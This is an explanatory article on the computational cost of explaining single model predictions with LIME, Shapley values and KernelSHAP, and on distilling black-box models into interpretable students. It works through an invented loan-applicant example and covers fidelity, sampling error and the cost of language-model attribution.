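# The computational cost of explaining single predictions, and distilling black boxes into cheaper interpretable models

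## What it means to explain one prediction, and what distillation is

Explainable machine learning is the field that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of trained models. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. It takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. Some models are simple enough for a person to work through by hand. Others, especially neural networks, contain thousands or billions of fitted numbers (parameters), and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why a particular applicant got a high probability of default.

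Researchers have built many methods for finding the reasons behind a model's prediction after it is made. Many of these run the model repeatedly on altered copies of the case, so explaining a prediction can take hundreds of times as much computation as making it. One way to avoid this is distillation, which means training a second, simpler model to imitate the first and reading the simpler one instead.

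### One loan application

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to estimate an applicant's probability of default from four features: income, existing debt, payments missed in the past year, and years in the current job. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above 0.5. This network is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its parameters why it produced a given output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to models that their owners keep secret, but the lender's staff can see every parameter of this one.

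Opaque credit scoring can affect people's finances. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which three large US credit bureaus gave 29% of consumers scores that differed by at least fifty points. A gap that size can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage.

An interpretable model has a form that shows how it reached an output. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, if-then rules and linear models as the recognised kinds, though a very deep tree is hard for anyone to follow. Rudin doubts that a single definition could suit every field, and describes interpretable models as those whose form a designer has constrained to make them useful to someone.

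When the lender refuses an applicant, she wants a per-instance explanation, which is an account of why the model gave this output for this input. Much of the literature calls this a "local explanation", as opposed to a global explanation of the whole model. The most common form is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its effect on the output. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

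The simplest way to get such scores is to change one feature at a time and run the network again. Suppose the network gives our applicant a 0.72 probability of default. The lender replaces each of her values in turn with that of an average applicant (the figures are invented):

| Feature replaced | New output | Score for the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| Existing debt | 0.63 | +0.09 |
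| Missed payments | 0.41 | +0.31 |
| Years in job | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Her missed payments caused most of the harm to her application, and her time in the job helped it a little. Each altered copy of her application is called a perturbation, and each run of the network on one input is called a model evaluation. This explanation took five evaluations, one for the original application and four for the copies.

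Five is too few for most purposes. If missed payments raise the network's predicted risk only when debt is also high, then undoing either one removes the same rise, and the method attributes the whole rise to each feature. A method has to change several features together to detect such combinations. The number of combinations of kept and replaced values grows from 16 with four features to 1,048,576 with twenty. The two best-known approaches sample from these combinations. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a local surrogate, which is a simple model of the black box's outputs on perturbations of one input. Methods based on Shapley values estimate a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

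Attributions can be computed from gradients as well as by perturbation. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) covers both approaches. Gradient methods send a signal backwards through the network to measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. They need few passes but require access to the network's internals, which an outsider with only inputs and outputs doesn't have.

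### What an explanation costs

For a method that works by perturbation, the cost of one explanation is

$$C = n \cdot c + f$$

where *n* is the number of model evaluations, *c* the cost of each, and *f* the cost of fitting whatever the method fits to the results, for instance LIME's local surrogate. In the table above *f* is practically nothing. With a large black box the first term usually swamps the second.

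If one evaluation of the lender's network takes two milliseconds and an explanation uses 1,000 evaluations, each explanation takes two seconds of computing. That is short enough for a single application, but explaining 50,000 applications takes almost 28 hours. With a network a hundred times slower, the same job takes nearly four months on the same machine. Running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing.

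Other methods pay a large sum once and little afterwards. If the one-off cost is *F* and each later explanation costs *C′*, the method becomes cheaper than perturbation after

$$k^* = \frac{F}{C - C'}$$

explanations, provided that *C′* is smaller than *C*. This number is the break-even point. A lender with twelve disputed refusals a year may never reach it, while one that must explain every decision could pass it in a morning.

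### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, rather than only on the true labels. The early work aimed to make models smaller and faster, not to explain them. Averaging the predictions of many models can improve accuracy, but such an ensemble is large and slow to run. In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues compressed an ensemble by passing unlabelled data through it and training a single small network to reproduce its scores. Ba and Caruana recall in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate.

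Distillation took its present name and form from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The paper starts from the idea that a teacher's probabilities carry more information than its labels. Two applicants refused with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.97 get the same label, even though the teacher rates them very differently. With more than two classes, the probabilities of the wrong answers are also informative. For example, they can show that one handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7.

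The trouble is that a confident teacher gives the wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the outputs. A classifying network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class *i*, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the lender's network sorts applicants into three groups (pays on time, pays late, defaults) and gives one applicant logits of 6, 2 and 0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. At *T* = 4 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The groups are still ranked in the same order, but the student now gets a usable signal that this applicant resembles a late payer more than a defaulter.

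The student trains on a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

*p* stands for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the student's and *y* for the true label. The superscript gives the temperature. *H* is the cross-entropy, $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$, which for a given *a* is smallest when *b* = *a*. The first term therefore trains the student to match the teacher's softened outputs, and the second trains it to match the true label. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a much lower weight on the second term. Softening scales the first term's gradients by roughly 1/*T*², so multiplying that term by *T*² keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes.

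Ba and Caruana train the student to match the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities. They point out that logits of (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) produce identical probabilities, although the teacher has treated the two cases quite differently. Training on softened probabilities is nearly equivalent to matching logits when the temperature $T$ is high and the logits are centred on zero. The gradient of the softened loss with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is then approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and *N* is the number of classes, and this is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits up to a constant factor.

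Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network trained on the labels without regularisation (the usual safeguards against overfitting) made 146. When also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20, the smaller network made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After they corrected one parameter, the smaller network's bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

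Distillation has two limits that matter for lending. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that an overconfident teacher produces soft targets that look like plain labels, so distillation adds little. The best temperature also depends on the size of the student, which matters because models that people can read tend to be small. Hinton and colleagues found that any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units in each hidden layer, but a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. They suggest that a very small student does better when it ignores some of the information in the teacher's outputs.

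### From a smaller model to a readable one

In all this early work, the student's purpose was to make predictions with less computation. It was usually another neural network, as opaque as its teacher. Distillation was later used for explanation, which requires a student that people can interpret. Ras and colleagues define this use as training a separate "white-box" model to mimic the network's input-output behaviour. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call the same strategy model induction and the resulting model a proxy or surrogate. The lender might train a short decision tree on its network's outputs and give each refused applicant the branch that applies to her.

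Labelling 100,000 past applications with the network takes 100,000 evaluations, as many as explaining 100 applicants' predictions at 1,000 evaluations each. Ignoring the computation needed to fit the tree, distillation takes less computation once the lender has more than 100 predictions to explain, because each explanation from the tree takes almost none.

In self-distillation, the student is built from, or trained together with, the network that teaches it. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher and student have the same architecture and the student can outperform the teacher.

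How to judge the student also depends on its purpose. Good predictions are enough if a lender only wants a faster classifier, but to explain its network's refusals, the lender needs a student that refuses the same people for the same reasons.

### Accuracy, fidelity and explanation agreement

Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true labels. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in model's outputs match those of the black box. Guidotti and colleagues compute it like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels. Lakkaraju and Bastani write it as one minus the expected disagreement between the two models over the data (*How do I fool you?*, 2019). Explanation agreement is how closely attributions computed on the stand-in match those computed on the black box.

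An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Strip the lender's case down to two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether her account is overdrawn. The network refuses everyone who has missed a payment and ignores overdrafts. The student has latched on to the overdraft and ignores missed payments. Among 100 past applicants the two features nearly always go together:

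| Missed payment | Overdrawn | Applicants | Network | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 28 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Yes | No | 2 | Refuses | Approves |
| No | Yes | 2 | Approves | Refuses |
| No | No | 68 | Approves | Approves |

The two models agree on 96 of the 100 applicants, so fidelity is 96%. Suppose 79 of those 96 shared decisions are right, and that the network is right about one of the four disputed applicants and the student about the other three. Then the network's accuracy is 80% and the student's is 82%, and the student is more accurate only because of the cases where it differs from the network.

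Suppose an applicant with both a missed payment and an overdraft is refused, and we explain the refusal by switching off one feature at a time. The missed payment scores 1 and the overdraft 0 on the network, while the student gives the reverse, so explanation agreement for this applicant is zero. If she pays off her overdraft because of the student's explanation and applies again, the network will refuse her again. Only the four applicants in the middle rows could have exposed the problem, and they barely affect an average over a hundred people. If the two features always occurred together, fidelity would be 100% and the student's explanation would be just as misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove more generally that a stand-in can have perfect fidelity and still mislead people about which features the black box uses.

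Real students often fall well short of 96% agreement with their teachers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an 18-layer student and a 50-layer teacher. When training put the most weight on the teacher's outputs, the student reached 70.3% accuracy, against 68.0% for the same small network trained without a teacher. But it still disagreed with its teacher on 23.5% of predictions, surprisingly close to the 26.4% for the network trained without one. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found large mismatches even where the student had the capacity to match its teacher exactly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the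 teacher. A lender therefore cannot infer from a student's good accuracy that it has copied the network.

Some authors use "fidelity" in a stronger sense, which can cause confusion. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) it means the agreement between an explanation and the mechanisms the model actually used, which is closer to what explanation agreement is meant to measure. The overdraft student has no fidelity by this definition. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) keeps the sense of matching predictions.

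### Ways to lower the bill

If 1,000 evaluations per refusal take too much computation, a lender can keep its network and use fewer evaluations or ones that take less computation. It can train an amortised explainer, a network trained once to produce attributions for any new applicant in a single run. It can distil the network into an interpretable student, possibly one made from the network itself, and read its explanations from that. Or it can use an interpretable model for the lending decisions themselves, which leaves no black box to explain. The choice depends on whether an interpretable model must be less accurate and whether an explanation of a substitute model is true of the original. Both questions are disputed. On the first, Rudin calls the loss of accuracy a myth, while Lakkaraju and Bastani consider it typical.

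## Why explaining one prediction takes hundreds or thousands of model runs

Each run of a black box on an altered input yields one number. An explanation of 100 features contains 100 unknown scores, so it generally takes at least 100 runs, and more if the effect of one feature depends on another. LIME and methods based on Shapley values differ in which altered inputs they use and how they turn the outputs into scores.

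### LIME, step by step

The procedure is easiest to follow on a photograph. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a high probability of showing a lion, and someone wants to know which parts of the picture raised it. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard LIME software does in such a case:

| Step | What happens | Runs of the classifier |
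|---|---|---|
| Divide | The software splits the photograph into about 100 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours | 0 |
| Perturb | It makes 1,000 copies. For each copy it tosses a fair coin for every superpixel and paints over the losing ones with their average colour | 0 |
| Query | The classifier gives each copy a probability of showing a lion | 1,000 |
| Weight | Copies that keep more of the photograph get more weight | 0 |
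| Fit | A linear model learns to predict the probability from which superpixels remain | 0 |

A copy that keeps *k* of the *d* superpixels has the weight

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{k/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where the bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls. Its default value is 0.25. With 100 superpixels, a copy that keeps 90 of them has a weight of 0.98, and a copy that keeps 50 has a weight of 0.50. Coin tosses almost never leave 90 out of 100 superpixels intact, though. Nearly every copy keeps between 35 and 65, so this "local" explanation rests mostly on pictures with about half their area painted over.

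The last step finds the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the classifier's output for copy *i*, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the copy keeps superpixel *j* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel *j*. In the original method, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, a technique called the lasso first picks a small number of features, and an ordinary regression then fits coefficients for only those features. The software that Garreau and Mardaoui describe keeps every feature by default and adds a mild penalty on large coefficients. Users typically look at the five superpixels with the highest positive scores.

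With 100 superpixels, the regression has 101 unknowns, counting the intercept $\beta_0$. It needs at least 101 copies to have a unique solution, and many more to average out the random variation from the coin tosses. The size of the training set doesn't matter, because LIME doesn't use the training data here.

How long the runs take depends on the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports that explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one by Inception, Google's image classifier, took around ten minutes. If the Inception test also used 5,000 samples, each run took about 0.12 seconds.

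When a model is very small, running it no longer takes up most of the time needed to explain a prediction. In *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, Adejoh, Owoh and colleagues (2026) explained 100 predictions of a network with 306,305 parameters and 52 input features, using a Tesla T4 graphics processor. LIME took 0.354 seconds per prediction with 1,000 perturbations. The network needs only 0.060 milliseconds per input when it processes inputs in bulk, so 1,000 evaluations take about 0.06 seconds. Most of the remaining time presumably went to making the perturbed copies, fitting the regression and moving data. In the cost formula $C = n \cdot c + f$, *f* is the larger term here.

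### Shapley values and the eight subsets of three features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For explanations, the features are the players and the model's output is what they produce together. The Shapley value of feature *i* among *d* features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

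*N* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every subset that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

We can work this out for the refused loan applicant, to whom the lender's network gave a 0.72 probability of default. To keep the example to three features, we leave her years in the job at their true value throughout. A feature that is absent takes the value of an average applicant. Four of these outputs appeared in the earlier table, and the other four are also invented:

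| Features kept from her application | Network's output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.35 |
| Debt | 0.36 |
| Missed payments | 0.48 |
| Income, debt | 0.41 |
| Income, missed payments | 0.63 |
| Debt, missed payments | 0.66 |
| Income, debt, missed payments | 0.72 |

Adding her missed payments to nothing raises the output by 0.18. Adding them to income raises it by 0.28, to debt by 0.30, and to both by 0.31. The formula weights these four changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

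$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.18) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.28) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.31) = 0.26$$

The same calculation gives 0.09 for debt and 0.07 for income. The three values add up to 0.42, the gap between her 0.72 and the starting point of 0.30. Changing one feature at a time gave these features 0.31, 0.09 and 0.06, which add up to 0.46 because that method counts some of the effect twice.

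Shapley values add up to the whole gap, a property that *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) calls "efficiency". They are also attractive for explanation because features that contribute equally to every subset get equal values (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

The example took eight evaluations because three features have 2³ = 8 subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. At 50 milliseconds per evaluation, evaluating all 1,048,576 subsets of twenty features would take 14.6 hours, and thirty features would take about 1.7 years.

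The number of model runs also depends on how absent features are handled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common definitions of *v(S)*. The simplest replaces absent features with one fixed set of reference values, as we did here. Another averages the output over many reference cases, so with 100 past applicants as references, each subset takes 100 runs and twenty features take over 100 million. The third averages over cases that resemble the applicant in the features that are present, which requires an estimate of how the features vary together. The last two definitions agree only when the features are independent, so two programs can both compute exact Shapley values for the same applicant and return different numbers.

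### Sampling orders and sampling subsets

A long input has too many subsets to evaluate them all, so practical methods evaluate a sample. A Shapley value is an average over orderings of the features, so permutation sampling draws orderings at random. For each one, it starts from the reference case, restores the applicant's features one by one in that order, and records how much the output changes at each step.

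In the order missed payments, debt, income, the output goes from 0.30 to 0.48, then 0.66, then 0.72, so missed payments score 0.18, debt 0.18 and income 0.06. In the order income, debt, missed payments, the scores are 0.31 for missed payments, 0.06 for debt and 0.05 for income. Averaging the scores over all six possible orders again gives 0.26 for missed payments, 0.09 for debt and 0.07 for income.

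All the orders share a starting point, and each takes *d* evaluations after it, so *m* orders take *md* + 1 evaluations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives this count. The final output is also the same for every order, so reusing it can reduce the total to *m*(*d* − 1) + 2. A hundred orders of twenty features then take about 1,900 evaluations instead of a million.

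Lundberg and Lee took another route in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced the SHAP family of methods. Their KernelSHAP fits a linear model to outputs for different subsets, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out, the regression minimises

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

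The weight μ is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so the fitted model must match those two outputs exactly. According to *shapr* (2025), software can use a large constant such as a million instead.

The loan example shows why this works. The intercept must be 0.30, and the three scores must add up to 0.42. The six remaining subsets each have a weight of 1/3. One contains only missed payments, which add 0.18, and another contains everything except missed payments, which leaves the output 0.31 short of the full 0.72. These two figures average 0.245. The corresponding averages are 0.075 for debt and 0.055 for income. The three averages add up to 0.375, which is 0.045 too low. Least squares divides this shortfall equally, adding 0.015 to each, so the final scores are 0.26 for missed payments, 0.09 for debt and 0.07 for income.

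When there are too many subsets to evaluate, KernelSHAP samples them in proportion to their weights and always includes the empty and full ones. The weights are much larger for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With twenty features, about 30% of the draws come from the forty subsets that contain exactly one feature or lack exactly one. Fitting the regression to *n* sampled subsets takes *n* evaluations.

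Each model evaluation in KernelSHAP helps estimate every feature's score, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes as the method's main advantage. In permutation sampling, an evaluation helps estimate only the scores of the feature that has just joined and the one that joins next. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations for similar accuracy. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cautions that the proof that KernelSHAP's scores equal Shapley values applies only when the regression uses all subsets, and that the evidence for convergence with far fewer subsets came from simulation. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* cites later work showing that the sampled version approaches the Shapley values as the number of subsets grows.

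LIME and KernelSHAP can give quite different scores from similar data because they weight the samples differently. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans *p* superpixels, LIME gives each of them a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$. The Shapley value of each is $1/p$ if painting over any one of them switches the detector off. For a shape that spans four superpixels, LIME's scores are about 0.125 each and add up to about 0.5, while the Shapley values are 0.25 each and add up to 1. More samples don't close this gap, because the two methods converge on different numbers.

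### How many samples are enough

The error of a sampled average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If the changes in output have a standard deviation of σ across orders, an average over *m* random orders has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

For the loan applicant's missed payments, the six orders give changes of 0.18, 0.18, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.057. A standard error of 0.01 requires 33 random orders, or about 100 evaluations by the *md* + 1 count, and a standard error of 0.005 requires 132 orders, or about 400 evaluations. Sampling is unnecessary for three features, since eight evaluations give the exact answer. But it is practical for long inputs because the number of orders needed depends on how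 much the changes vary and doesn't necessarily grow with the number of features.

LIME's error follows the same rule. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that its scores converge as the sample grows, and their proof requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Their bound doesn't help in choosing a sample size, because it also contains the factors $d^7$ and $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the second factor is about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the bandwidth is small.

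A better guide is to run the same explanation twice with different random numbers and compare the results. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, did this for BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by current standards. They used a version trained to tell positive restaurant and business reviews from negative ones, took 500 reviews from a collection called Yelp-Polarity, and explained each review five times on an A100 graphics processor:

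| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared by the two top fives | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

With 200 subsets, a typical number in earlier research, two explanations of the same review by the same method shared about one of their five most important tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. With 25 subsets, the ranking was close to random. Even with 2,000, the correlation was just under 0.40, which Yang and colleagues treat as the minimum for a moderate correlation.

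These figures roughly match the square-root rule. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 subsets should cut the noise variance to a quarter. If two runs share the same underlying scores and differ only in noise, their correlation should then rise from 0.37 to about 0.70. The measured value was 0.63.

The advantage of 25 random orders over 8,000 subsets in the table is smaller than it looks, because the two counts use different units. A single order of a 150-token review takes 150 evaluations, so 25 orders take 3,751. Permutation sampling was also slower, in part because it restores the tokens one after another, whereas KernelSHAP can process its subsets in parallel. On a second dataset, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, 25 orders and 8,000 subsets produced almost the same correlation (0.75 and 0.76), but the orders took 128 seconds and the subsets 89.

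Longer texts made the rankings less stable, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that particular words and short phrases carry much of the meaning, and that a random subset of a long text is unlikely to keep all of them together. They also warn against using mean squared error to measure stability. It was 0.00 for KernelSHAP with 25 subsets, even though that setting had the least consistent ranking in the table.

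A lender's application form has far fewer features than a restaurant review, so explanations of its decisions should be steadier at the same sample size, but they could still change from one run to the next. A lender that gives each refused applicant the top reasons for the refusal should therefore check whether a second run returns the same reasons, which doubles the number of model runs.

More samples remove only the noise within a method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Part of that disagreement arises because the methods define an absent feature or a nearby case differently, and that part would remain even with unlimited model runs.

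Published runtimes for "SHAP" can also mislead because the name covers several algorithms. In the malware study, Adejoh and colleagues report 0.080 seconds per explanation for SHAP and 0.354 for LIME. They used a gradient-based version of SHAP, so their result is little guide to the speed of KernelSHAP, which can be much slower on the same model.

### When exact Shapley values are easy to compute

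Someone who can read the model's parameters, not just run it, may be able to avoid most of the $2^d$ evaluations. In a linear model, adding a feature changes the output by the same amount whatever other features are present. With one fixed reference case, a feature's Shapley value is therefore its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. In a decision tree, each leaf depends only on the features along its own branch, and the TreeSHAP algorithm uses this to compute exact Shapley values without listing every subset of features.

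A fast method of computing Shapley values for every model is unlikely to exist. Yang and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Deng and Papadimitriou that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, studied how hard Shapley values are to compute for different models when *v(S)* is an average over the possible values of the absent features. They proved that if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. Both are easy to compute for linear regression, single decision trees and sums of trees. For logistic regression and many neural networks, both are #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions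 of a logical formula.

Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression, even though people can read such a model fairly easily. The difficulty comes from the S-shaped curve that converts the model's weighted sum into a probability. A lender that explains the weighted sum itself (the log-odds of default) only has to solve the easy linear case. Dependence between features makes the problem harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that even trivial classifiers have intractable Shapley values under a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent only within each class.

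In 2021, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues extended the class of models for which exact Shapley values take polynomial time, provided the features are independent. The class now includes logical circuits in which the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature and the inputs to an OR gate are never true together. Binary decision trees and several larger families of diagrams can be written in this form.

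The answer also depends on how the user defines an absent feature. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of model when absent features take reference values, even if the data come from a hidden Markov model, a standard description of sequences whose parts depend on one another. It also proves that computing Shapley values under the same definitions is intractable for a wide range of neural networks and tree ensembles. This is consistent with the earlier result about sums of trees, which uses the fact that the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the individual trees' values. That rule doesn't help with an ensemble that decides by majority vote.

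These are results about exact values in the worst case, and they leave room for approximation. Suppose a model's output lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, a random sample of

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

orders puts one feature's estimate within ε of its Shapley value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence this comes to 2,952 orders, however many features there are. With twenty features that means about 59,000 evaluations, a large number but less than 6% of the full million. The bound assumes the worst possible variation, so most models need far fewer.

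An error of 0.05 is tolerable when the applicant's missed payments score 0.26, but in a 300-word review most scores are below 0.01, so noise of that size determines the ranking. A guarantee on the *relative* error would work for small scores. However, in 2023 Arenas and colleagues proved that no efficient randomized algorithm can provide one, even for some simple logical formulas, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The unstable word rankings in BERT's reviews show the same difficulty in practice.

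### What large language models add

BERT returned a single probability per run. A large language model that writes text may have to generate a whole answer for each evaluation, one token at a time. An attribution method also needs a number for each answer, so Naudot and colleagues compare each answer with the one the model gives to the full prompt. A second, smaller model turns both answers into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them serves as *v(S)*.

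They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on lists of four to ten symptoms, for which the model had to suggest a likely disease. They also counted the calls that each way of computing the scores requires. For a prompt with *n* features the counts, up to constant factors, are:

| Method | Calls | For *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, a new call each time a subset comes up | $n \cdot 2^n$ | 10,240 |
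| Exact Shapley values, each answer stored and reused | $2^n$ | 1,024 |
| Shapley values inside a sliding window of *w* = 3 neighbouring features | $2^w(n-w+1)$ | 64 |
| Removing one feature at a time | $n+1$ | 11 |

Measured runtimes followed the same pattern, growing exponentially with the number of symptoms for both exact versions and about linearly for the other two. The faster versions lose some of the properties that make Shapley values attractive. Scores from sliding windows may not add up to the total effect, and features that contribute equally can get different scores.

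Storing one answer per subset and reusing it saves calls and also ensures that the scores add up to the total effect. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so without storage the same subset of symptoms can produce one answer in the calculation for fever and another in the calculation for cough. The terms that should cancel then don't, and the scores no longer add up. But Naudot and colleagues point out that reusing answers may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several new answers per subset instead reduces the noise but doesn't guarantee that the scores add up, and generating ten answers per subset takes ten times as many calls.

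The number of model runs depends even more on the choice of features. A prompt of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ subsets if every token is a feature. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, give the example of grouping such a prompt into eight meaningful parts, which leaves 256 subsets. In a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, each document could be one feature, so ten documents would have 1,024 subsets. Even with grouping, exact values soon require too many runs. In one test, Vitale and colleagues dropped every prompt with more than twelve parts. A prompt with twelve parts already requires 4,096 generated answers, plus a comparison of each answer with the original.

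Anyone who explains a closed model through its owner's interface pays for each call. At invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, a call with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer costs a quarter of a cent. An explanation that uses 200 such calls costs 50 cents, and one that uses 4,096 costs about $10. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer cost more per call, as Naudot and colleagues note, because each call includes the reasoning.

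A whole study can require more than a million model calls. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect whether language models answer exam questions correctly. The main experiment used 285 questions and 200 subsets of adjectives per question, or 57,000 calls for each of five models. Two follow-ups, which tested where the adjective stands in the prompt and how adjectives interact, added 85,500 and 142,500 calls per model. The total across all five models was about 1,425,000 calls.

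Two hundred subsets is a small sample for 100 adjectives, especially because each output is only a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Malmqvist says the sample is large enough to detect the strongest adjectives and that the estimates for middling ones are noisier. Averaging over 285 questions reduces the noise. Even so, when he repeated the experiment with two of the models on a second set of exam questions, each model's new ranking of the adjectives had almost no correlation with its old one (0.002 and 0.019). He concludes that which adjectives are influential depends on the task. Sampling noise could produce the same result, and repeating the experiment on the original questions with new random subsets would help distinguish the two explanations.

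The follow-ups had the opposite problem, because they sampled 100 subsets of five adjectives, which have only 32 subsets in all. Running each subset once would have given exact Shapley values for that set of answers and saved more than half of the study's calls. The extra calls were useful only to the extent that the models' answers to the same prompt vary between calls.

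## Keeping the original model and asking it fewer or cheaper questions

The most direct way to find out why a network refused an applicant is to run that network. This avoids the risk, shown by the overdraft example, of explaining a student model's decision instead of the network's. The explanation still has sampling error, but more runs reduce it.

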